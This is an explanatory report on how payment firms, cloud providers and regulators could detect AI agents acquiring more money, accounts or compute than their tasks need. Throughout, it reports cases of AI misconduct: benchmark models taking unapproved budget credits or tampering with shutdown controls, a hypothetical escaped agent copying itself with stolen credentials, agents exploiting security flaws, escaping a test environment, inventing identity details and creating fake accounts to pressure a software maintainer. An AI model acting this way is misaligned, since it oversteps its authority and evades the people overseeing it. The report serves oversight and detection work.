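# Detecting AI Agent Resource Acquisition from Payment, Cloud and Compute Records

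## What outside companies can see when an AI agent gathers resources

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and acts on other systems, for example by running code, filling in forms and sending requests to outside companies. The deployer is whoever runs the agent and is responsible for it. Agents have begun to act as customers. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, announced in April that an agent can open an account on a user's behalf, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and put an application online, with no human involved except to accept the terms of service.

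An agent acquires resources when it gains money, accounts, computing power ("compute") or access that it can use later. Much of this is ordinary work, since even an agent that only keeps a small online shop running needs a server and a domain name. But a deployer who says its agent does only that may be mistaken or lying, so a regulator, insurer or supplier who wants to check the claim needs evidence from another source. An agent that gathers more than its task requires usually has to get the surplus from someone. Payment companies, cloud providers and sellers of compute keep their own records of what they supply, mostly for billing and fraud detection, and the deployer does not write those records. The question is whether these companies could use them to notice such an agent.

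### Why a surplus is a warning sign, and a weak one

Money, accounts and compute are useful for almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who also counted self-preservation among these intermediate goals. An outside observer can apply the thesis without knowing an agent's final goal. An agent that runs a shop, one that sends spam and one with a goal nobody intended would all find extra servers useful, so the observer can monitor the servers.

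Philosophers disagree about whether agents will pursue resources just because they are useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that resources raise the chance of success for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue them regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An artificial agent may likewise have several aims that limit one another.

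Tarsney is more sympathetic but reaches a limited result. Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree and asks what it would choose if its preferences over final outcomes were random. In that case, the option that gives more power is often the better choice. But Tarsney also proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, whether a thousand dollars gives an agent more power than a month of rented servers depends on what the agent wants to do. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but an agent spending on a company card is hardly in that position.

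Experiments give a better idea of what a surplus might mean. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes seven workplace tasks run on isolated test computers, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud budget runs short and the agent can take credits from another team without finance approval. In another, it can submit a job for GPUs, the chips that run AI models, under an account with more privileges than its own. Other shortcuts involve tampering with shutdown controls. The ten models tested took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

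The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that route. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, transferred them from another team and noted that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and stopped.

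A ledger would show the transfer of the 500 credits, but not whether GLM-5.1 tends to seek resources in general or was only trying to finish its current task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also separate actions from motives. Their benchmark records actions, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

There is also no single rate at which AI agents seek resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 successive training versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. A second model judged whether each answer contained worrying reasoning, such as about evading shutdown or running copies of itself. The share of answers that did was 25.0% after initial fine-tuning, 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and 11.8% in the final version. Two judge models agreed on only about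 69% of the labels on average, and the test measured written answers rather than purchases. Still, a supplier that learned what to expect from one version of an agent could be wrong about the next.

### Measuring acquisitions against the task

An outside company can track three quantities. Spending is the money that leaves the agent's or deployer's accounts over some period. Account creation is the opening of new accounts with sellers, platforms or payment firms. Growth in capacity is a rise in the compute, storage or usage quota available to the agent. These quantities overlap, but none can replace the others. Opening an account on a free plan adds nothing to spending. A higher GPU quota adds capacity even before the agent uses any of it. A large bill for a single computation may add no capacity the agent can use afterwards.

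An agent goes beyond its stated task when it acquires more than the spending baseline, which is the range of spending, accounts and compute that the task should need. In the shop example, the baseline might be a bill of $40 to $80 a month, three accounts and one small server (these figures are invented). A December bill of $150 could be due to Christmas trade. Eleven accounts at four hosting companies plus a rented GPU would be harder to explain, even if introductory credits kept the bill under $80.

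To judge whether a purchase is unusual, a seller has to know what kind of business the customer runs as well as what it buys. A seller that knows only the purchases can see growth, which most sellers welcome. Spending $2,000 on GPU time is trivial for an AI laboratory but absurd for a small shop.

### One purchase, from the agent to the server

Suppose the shop's agent decides to rent a bigger server from a cloud provider and pay with the deployer's card. Renting servers, storage and networks this way is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Several companies may handle the purchase, and each sees a different part of it.

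Cloudflare worked with Stripe, a payment processor, to design a way for AI agents to buy services. The agent asks for a catalogue of services and picks one. Stripe vouches for the identity of the signed-in user, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user doesn't have one. Stripe then sends a payment token, a limited permission to charge the card, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

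Stripe is unusually well placed to see what an agent buys through its Projects service, which, according to Stripe's documentation, tracks the linked provider accounts, the resources in each project and the monthly spending by provider. It doesn't have these records for anything the agent buys another way. The spending limit applies to each provider separately, so the default of $100 a month allows $300 across three providers. The catalogue lists more than 60 providers, so an agent could in principle spend about $6,000 a month without exceeding any single limit.

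The seller learns less about the buyer. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists a name, the card's brand, country and last four digits, the maximum charge, an expiry time and a field for details of the agent. The token hides the full card number, according to Stripe's guide. The seller can tell from this that the payment is good, and perhaps that an agent is making it, but can't see other purchases on the same card.

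The deployer's bank knows more about who its customer is than about what the customer buys. Banks carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish a customer's identity before or while the bank serves them. They also run transaction monitoring, in which software flags payment patterns that suggest crime and staff review what it flags. Marqeta (2023), a card-issuing platform, describes the standard payment record as the card number, amount, currency, date, and the merchant's name and category code. Most merchants never send more than that. Corpay, a business payments company, describes two more detailed levels. One adds sales tax and a customer code, and the other adds line items with descriptions, quantities and unit costs. But line items are sent only for commercial card payments, according to Intuit, whose QuickBooks software passes them to Visa and Mastercard. So the bank can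 typically see that $60 went to a cloud company on a certain day, but not whether it paid for a web server or an hour on a cluster of GPUs.

A deployer may buy cloud services through a reseller, which changes the names on the billing records. *Field Notes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an arrangement in which the reseller invoices the customer and the billing data for all the reseller's customers collects in the reseller's own account. One reseller, Cloudvisor, says it gets the information it needs to write invoices but has no access to customers' workloads or data. The provider can no longer see who is paying, because the AWS program guide requires the tax or billing details on a customer's account to be changed to the distributor's when the customer moves the account to a distributor.

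The contract determines whether the provider has the end customer's name on record. In two older reseller models, AWS defined the account owner as whoever had accepted its customer agreement and held the main email address, which could be the customer or the reseller. SoftwareOne, a reseller, says AWS is phasing out those models. Under the replacement, which AWS opened to resellers in November 2025 (AWS, 2025), the reseller takes on the bill and the customer keeps control of its own management account. The customer sees prices that the reseller has set, so two accurate records of the same server can show different amounts.

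The cloud provider knows the most about capacity because it can see which machines the account rents, how many, and for how long. It does not see what the agent rents from competitors, and its duties to verify customers' identities differ from a bank's. Usually nobody has told it what the agent is for. Only the deployer has the stated task, the full list of purchases and the reasons for them all together, so an outsider who wants the same information has to rely on the deployer's word, which it was trying to avoid.

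### Escaped agents, authorised agents and closed records

How useful these partial views are depends on what has gone wrong. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation about how one might detect AI systems outside human control. They use two threat models, which they describe as exploratory.

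In the first, which they call the power-seeking agent, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and accumulates compute, money and other resources. Their hypothetical agent starts inside a laboratory, files legitimate-looking requests for more compute, copies itself to outside cloud servers with stolen credentials, and later covers its costs with cryptocurrency earned from rewards for reporting software flaws. An agent like this has to deal with outside suppliers, so it can leave traces with them, though the traces may be small. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent, producing 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, would cost around $75 a day. That is roughly $2,250 a month, which would be an unremarkable cloud bill for a small software company. An agent that breaks into other people's machines might pay nothing.

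In the other model, institutional compromise, an institution deliberately lets an agent in, and the agent then exceeds its remit. The example is a defence ministry's logistics system that reroutes supplies and makes procurement decisions against commanders' intentions. Purchase records help much less here, since the access is authorised and the institution's own money is spent through its normal channels. Small cases can be just as invisible to a payment company. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and it exploited a security flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit. His bank records would have shown, at most, a payment to a gym.

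Purchase records are better suited to a case between these two than to either one. In this case, an authorised agent begins to acquire outside resources that nobody approved. Its deployer is known, its purchases can be compared with its task, and the sellers keep accounts. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues cited assessments that deployed systems could not yet do this on their own. By August, Axios was reporting OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

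Bollinger and colleagues also classify the traces agents leave according to who can access them. Open traces, such as activity in public code repositories and entries in AI incident databases, are available to anyone with standard tools. Semi-open traces are observable in principle but require access to a platform or network. Closed traces, such as a model's internal activity logs, require inside access, legal process or physical presence at the machine. Many of the most revealing records are closed, including cloud bills, which an investigator working from public sources will rarely see unless someone leaks them.

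Payment and cloud records are "closed" to investigators, but banks and cloud providers handle them every day. The obstacle is that these companies are not the ones looking for runaway agents. The researchers rate the feasibility of spotting an agent's unexpected outside connections, or its copying of itself across servers, as low from open sources and high with regulatory access. These ratings are working estimates, which they expect to revise. One of their interviewees called it "deeply unlikely" that companies would open such data voluntarily and said regulation was the only realistic way to get access.

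## Checking who opens the account: from bank rules to cloud rules

Rules for identifying cloud customers are usually modelled on those for banks, which governments already require to find out who their customers are and keep the evidence. Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to put a similar duty on companies that rent out computers. An identity check gives a supplier someone to ask if it notices something odd, but it can't show that an agent has gone beyond its task.

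### The bank's five steps, with software filling in the form

A bank first identifies the customer by collecting claims about who they are. US banks must get at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number from a person, and much the same from a company. Software can complete such a form in seconds, which is legitimate if the deployer told it to. An agent isn't a legal person and has no date of birth, so it can only answer truthfully by giving the details of a person or company.

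Next the bank checks the claims against evidence that the applicant should not be able to fake, such as a passport, a credit file or an entry in a company register. Some banks also require a live picture of the applicant's face. Software may fail these checks, but an agent that holds its deployer's documents might pass them, with or without the deployer's permission. If it acts without permission, the bank's record will accurately describe the deployer, who won't know the account exists.

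If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. The general US standard is to name everyone who holds at least 25% of the equity, plus one person with significant responsibility for running the business. Because this test depends on shares and job titles, an AI agent with neither could direct every payment the company makes and the bank's file would still be correct.

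The bank then rates the risk, partly from what the customer expects to do with the account. A shop might tell its bank to expect $5,000 of card receipts a month and a few regular suppliers. That is the nearest thing in banking to a stated task, though it describes the business and not the software running it. (Know-your-agent schemes try to add the software.)

Finally, the bank re-checks its customers on a schedule or when something changes, such as the company's ownership. Schedules of a year or more suit businesses that change slowly, but a deployer can replace the model behind its agent overnight without changing anything in the bank's file. The replacement could matter a good deal, given how much versions of a single model differed in the tests by Alparslan and colleagues.

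Cloud providers have traditionally asked new customers for much less information than banks do. In 2021 the US Commerce Department consulted providers and others about what providers collect. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, summarises the replies: providers collected no uniform set of data, but normally required an email address and a payment method.

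A card payment gives a provider some indirect verification, because a bank checked the cardholder before issuing the card. But the bank's check doesn't show the provider whether the cardholder wanted the server.

### From hackers to AI developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. It was the first attempt to make cloud providers check identities, and it was aimed at hackers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign attackers would rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and quickly move to new ones. Foreign resellers might keep no record of who the attackers were, so investigators had nobody to send a legal demand to.

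The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person opening or keeping an account. It also authorised two special measures, which let Commerce ban or restrict accounts from a foreign jurisdiction where many people abused American cloud services, or accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of abuse.

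An escaped agent that copies itself from server to server would behave rather like these hackers. But it has no nationality of its own, so a rule about foreign customers wouldn't apply if the identity on its account were American.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) shifted the focus from hackers to the developers of the most capable AI models. At the time, US providers did not have to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Under the proposal, providers would apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks to any customer whose use passed a threshold of total computational operations. They could calculate this total from their billing records, since they already charge by the chip-hour. They would collect information on these customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk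 profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

Egan and Heim preferred this to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business away from American companies and push China towards its own suppliers. They also thought rented compute was easier to control than exported chips, which can't be recalled, because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time.

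In one footnote, they consider the possibility that the customer is itself an AI agent, such as a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to get more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They argue that providers should therefore make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. In another footnote, they exclude large-scale inference (running models that are already trained) from the paper's scope, though they allow that overseeing it might be useful later. The two footnotes are in tension because a worm-like model has already been trained and needs inference to keep going, and a threshold designed for frontier training runs would be far above what a few copies use.

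By the time the Commerce Department published its proposed rule in January 2024, it had a second order to carry out, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which added AI. The proposal would mainly require US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report to the department when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

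This proposal required an identity check however little a foreign customer bought, even one small server, which makes it the scheme best suited to finding the person behind a small agent. But President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the duties on resellers. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule.

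In June 2026 members of Congress were proposing a milder, voluntary approach. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, introduced by Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

### Renting a chip that one may not buy

By then most of the political effort had gone into export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces the problem to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations. The Bureau reaffirmed this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent time on one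 in a third country.

The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law. Its central definition, given in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, covers a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such access and, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, would extend the existing licensing and enforcement provisions to it. On that description, a cloud provider would not have to carry out new identity checks until the department wrote rules requiring them.

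Congressman Mike Lawler brought the bill to the House floor on 12 January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, a result Lawler celebrated in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee, where it was still in June. The committee also has the Senate's own version, which David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

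In early December, the committee's chair backed adding a set of chip export bills to the annual defence package, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three bills. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act will become law with them.

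Meanwhile, the Commerce Department used its existing powers in January 2026 to attach a KYC condition to some chip exports. The condition requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

A much broader interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives its purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. (Since a recent executive order, US regulations use "super intelligence" where they used to use "artificial intelligence".)

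The rule controls chips according to what the data centre will do with them, and still doesn't treat renting out compute as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), most importantly China.

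Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or across "linked data centers". The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, is exempt.

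In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership by anyone in the listed countries.

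This resembles the bank's search for a beneficial owner, but a bank has to trace ownership to a human being, whereas this search can stop at the company or its ultimate parent, because the licence depends on where they are based. For an agent, theеxport rule therefore applies according to where its deployer or the deployer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. An agent working for a shop in Ohio or Leeds is outside the control however much compute it rents, as long as the shop has no parent company in a listed country.

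### The threshold beside one busy agent

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its most powerful version. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros and doesn't count for export purposes.)

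989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, the threshold is only about 330 chips.

Rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $45,600 a day. Bollinger and colleagues' estimate for a highly active agent was around $75 a day, so the threshold is about 600 times higher. If the agent's daily spending doubled every week, it would take about nine doublings to get there, since log₂(45,600 ÷ 75) ≈ 9.2. The result isn't very sensitive to the price:

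| Assumed price per H100-hour | Daily cost of 760 chips | Multiple of $75 a day | Weekly doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | about $36,500 | 490 | 8.9 |
| $2.50 | about $45,600 | 610 | 9.2 |
| $4.00 | about $73,000 | 970 | 9.9 |

The weekly doubling is an illustration, and nobody has observed an agent growing at that rate. An agent that did would be spending $38,400 a day in its tenth week and would have spent about $537,000 in total by the end of that week. At $2.50 a chip-hour, it would still be below the threshold. Ideally, a bank or a cloud salesperson would have asked questions by then.

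The comparison mixes buying tokens with renting chips. The $75 buys output from a model company at $15 per million tokens. Spent on chips instead, it would rent 1.25 H100s around the clock, less than 0.2% of the threshold. An agent that buys tokens rents no chips, so the data centre's customer is the model company, and the agent is one of perhaps millions of that company's users. Bollinger and colleagues also warn against assuming that an agent would pay for compute, since it might use what its deployer already had and disguise what it was doing.

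The November rule would therefore not cover a single busy agent, or several hundred together, even if a Chinese company deployed them. If the deployer is based in a country that isn't on the list, the rule wouldn't cover its agents at any scale. These gaps are consistent with the rule's purpose, which is to limit China's access to large-scale compute, but they mean that the strongest identity duty now in force for rented compute hardly applies to small agents.

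### What it would cost to check everyone

A rule that covered an agent spending $75 a day would also cover a great many ordinary customers. Even the 2024 proposal, which was limited to foreigners, would have affected Americans to some extent, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

Most respondents to the Commerce Department's consultation expected the cost to be substantial. Some feared that foreign customers would switch to providers in other countries if the US restricted accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that at least some providers would face new costs. In response, it let identity programmes vary with a provider's size, complexity and risk, and offered the exemption for providers with good security practices.

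That helps small providers more than it helps with small customers. If one identity check cost $5 (an invented figure), it would be negligible next to a $45,600 daily bill but could use up a month's profit on a $10 server.

The main privacy objection concerned European and Californian data protection law. The department replied, with little argument, that its rule would be consistent with these laws because they either did not protect the information or had an exemption that allowed providers to collect it. Executive Order 13984 requires limits on third parties' access to the data, but a provider that had never held passport details would still have to start protecting them from thieves.

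Egan and Heim point out that providers already know how much compute each customer uses, so a threshold based on usage needs no new surveillance, and only the few customers above it have to prove who they are. This is a better reply, at least for their own scheme, but it gets weaker as the threshold falls. At $75 a day, the scheme would collect identity documents from small software companies and students, and lose most of its privacy advantage.

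Some respondents made the more basic objection that identity checks would be ineffective because malicious actors, by which they meant human hackers, are savvy enough to avoid them.

### How agents have fared with identity checks

There is little evidence on AI agents, and the most systematic study is old. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, broke self-replication down into skills such as obtaining compute and copying a model's weights. The five leading models of the time could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass KYC checks. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families.

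In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on RepliBench above 60%, compared with under 5% for models from 2023. That figure covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how much models had improved at passing identity checks. But after another year of progress, it would be unwise to rely on the weakness that the first tests found.

Some forms ask for details that nobody verifies. In CRUX, a trial in which an agent had to get an app into an app store, the agent invented a phone number, which took no special skill. A false number works until somebody calls it or sends it a code.

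In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. Accounts for commenting on software usually require little more than an email address, so the incident is better evidence that a model will create fake identities than that it could get one past a bank's identity checks.

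A bank-style check at cloud providers would probably stop some of this and make invented customers harder to maintain. It would do much less about an agent that uses its deployer's real name. If the shop's agent opens accounts with four hosting companies and gives the owner's details each time, all four can verify the owner and find nothing wrong, so they would have no reason to contact the owner.

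## Recording what the agent is for and what it may spend

A hosting company that has verified the shop's owner still can't tell whether the shop needs the server, because it can't look up the agent's task or what the task should cost. The deployer may have put these in a prompt or an email, or never written them down.

Without a written record of a customer's task, a seller can only compare the customer with its own past or with other customers. Either comparison may reveal unusual purchases, but a shop that is doing well can look much like an agent stockpiling servers. An agent that has bought too much since its first day will look consistent with its own past.

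Payment companies have begun to create records that could help, but they designed these records mainly to settle disputes over who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The records therefore show more clearly that someone allowed a purchase than why the agent made it.

### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 companies supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is now developing the protocol. AP2 produces digital records of what a user has allowed, called "mandates", but doesn't move money itself. Each mandate carries a cryptographic signature, so a recipient can check who issued it and whether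 anyone has altered it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that the agent makes alone. In the second case, the shop's owner might want the agent to buy a year of hosting as soon as the price falls below $500, without asking again.

1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable hosting plans and sellers. The payment mandate gives the $500 maximum and the card to use.
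2. A "trusted surface", such as a phone screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the owner both drafts. The owner approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. These mandates are "open" because they set limits without specifying a final purchase. They also contain a key that ties them to this agent.
3. When the price falls, the agent fills a basket, and the hosting company returns a signed statement of the plan and its price.
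4. The agent creates "closed" mandates for this one purchase and signs them itself. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the hosting company's statement.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the owner's digital wallet, which checks the price and seller against the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the hosting company, which checks the plan against the owner's list. The company's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this basket. The company and the processor then return signed receipts.

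An owner who is present can approve the final basket directly, so the open mandates are unnecessary. A seller that is unsure whether a basket meets the limits can bring the owner back to approve it.

Afterwards, the hosting company can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the wallet, the card network and the processor can produce the payment mandate and its receipt. Only the agent's side has both sets, unless one company plays several roles. The specification doesn't say how long anyone must keep these records.

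This separation is deliberate, because the privacy rules in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* require the agent to reveal only the limits that matter for the current purchase. If the owner has approved three hosting companies, each needs to see only its own name. That protects the owner's privacy, but it also prevents a hosting company from telling from the mandate that the agent is shopping at the other two. In a dispute, someone who obtains both mandates can match them by their shared fingerprint.

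### Limits on money, sellers and goods

AP2 has fields for most of the things an owner might want to limit. The payment fields come from AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

| What the owner wants to limit | AP2 field | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Amount range | Payment companies |
| Total spending | Budget | Payment companies |
| Frequency of payments | Agent recurrence | Payment companies |
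| Who gets the money | Allowed payees, allowed merchants | Payment companies and seller |
| What the agent buys | Line items | Seller |
| What the purchase is for | None | Nobody |

The line items are the closest a mandate comes to stating the agent's purpose. A rack of GPUs isn't consistent with running a shop, but one small server is equally consistent with running a shop or sending spam. The budget field limits the total of repeated payments under one open mandate, not what the agent spends under another mandate on another card.

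Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, so somebody could create a purpose field. They would have to supply a rule for evaluating it, and the check must run in ordinary code without a language model. Such code can easily confirm that $480 is less than $500, but it is much harder to write a rule that determines whether a GPU helps to reconcile invoices. A list of permitted product categories would work if someone had already translated the task into categories.

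American Express goes a little further towards recording a purpose. According to its *The next generation of commerce*, the company's developer kit registers agents, captures what the cardholder intends to buy and can add details of the basket. The recorded intention is still only to make a particular purchase. A record that the shop meant to rent a GPU would settle a dispute about the rental, but it would not show why the shop needs a GPU.

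The other card networks have concentrated on recognising agents and controlling their payments, so a seller could use all their tools and still not know what an agent is for. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets developers register agents, and Mastercard (2026) announced that an agent had made a live ride booking in South Korea in March. Visa's *Agentic payments* describes a product that lets a business set payment preferences and controls, and the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps a business recognise trusted agents.

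### Know-your-agent checks

PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a supplier that receives an order from a purchasing agent and can't verify whether the agent is genuine or within its limits. "Know-your-agent" schemes are meant to fix this by extending the bank's identity checks to software. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, proposes five checks and adds continuing monitoring:

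- Identity: who operates the agent, and which person or company is legally responsible for it?
- Capability: which model and tools does the agent use, and what can it do with them?
- Authority: which accounts may it use, how much may it spend, and with whom?
- Provenance: what evidence connects an action to an instruction, a model version and a data source?
- Recourse: who can pause the agent, dispute what it did or put it right?
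- Monitoring: has the agent changed its model, tools or suppliers since the last check?

Gong stresses that an agent's ability to do something, such as open a hosting account, does not give it the authority to do so. The authority check is the most useful one for judging a surplus, since its evidence includes the mandate, the spending limits and the approved suppliers. Bank checks miss a change of model, but monitoring could catch it.

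These checks don't yet have a common format. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for agents. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September on a way for card networks, wallets and marketplaces to recognise one another's trusted agents.

Two pilots have put parts of know-your-agent into practice. In October 2026 Visa began one with BILL, which makes bill-payment software, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payment. The agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026) says no human authenticates these payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) explains that Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate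 the agent before BILL completes the payment.

In this pilot, the invoice defines a small task for the agent by giving the payee, the amount and the reason for payment. It also leaves the agent little room to acquire anything, so the pilot is more a test of whether a supplier can recognise an agent than of whether anyone can catch one that buys too much.

The other pilot, between J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card, is closer to what a seller would need, because the supplier consulted a written task before supplying anything. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency exchanges to keep enough money there. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and compared each request with a signed mandate that Hyundai Card owned. Kinexys's own agent could then make the trade, pass the request to a human or refuse it.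 The task in the mandate was unusually easy to check, since Kinexys runs the account and can presumably see when it is short of euros.

The companies have completed the first phase of the Kinexys pilot, in which one agent dealt with one other. Daly gives no figures from either pilot for mistakes, refusals or attempts to exceed a mandate, so it is too early to say how well the checks work. Daly also thinks agents are far from choosing suppliers, negotiating and paying on their own, but they may be closer than that. According to The Paypers, Visa and Lianlian DigiTech reported that Lianlian's agent found and compared suppliers for a product sample, then ordered and paid, within spending controls the business had set.

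### A baseline for an invoice agent

A useful baseline needs a task that someone can count. For example, an agent might reconcile 2,000 invoices a month, matching each one with an order and a payment. It might use 50,000 tokens per invoice, at $15 per million tokens, and run on a $50 server.

2,000 × 50,000 = 100 million tokens

100 × $15 = $1,500

$1,500 + $50 = $1,550 a month

The deployer might set the limit at twice this, $3,100, to leave room for difficult invoices and repeated attempts. It might also forbid new accounts, because the task doesn't require any. Even a free account at another hosting company would then be worth asking about.

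The limit should grow only if the work does. For *n* invoices, the expected cost is $50 + $0.75*n*, and the limit is double that:

| Invoices in the month | Expected cost | Limit | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $800 | $1,600 | $800 |
| 2,000 | $1,550 | $3,100 | $1,550 |
| 3,000 | $2,300 | $4,600 | $2,300 |

With a fixed limit of $3,100, the slack in a 1,000-invoice month would be $2,300 instead of $800. The invoice count has to come from a system that the agent can't edit, or the agent could raise its own limit by inventing invoices. It would be wise to declare the number of tokens as well as the dollars, because the same money would buy twice as many tokens if the price per token halved.

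Even this baseline would miss a fair amount. Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent costs about $2,250 a month. In a normal month, the slack in the invoice agent's limit would pay for a second agent working at about two-thirds of that pace. In a month with 3,000 invoices, it would pay for one working at full pace. Setting the limit at 1.2 times the expected cost would cut the slack in a normal month to $310, but a run of badly scanned invoices could then set off an alert.

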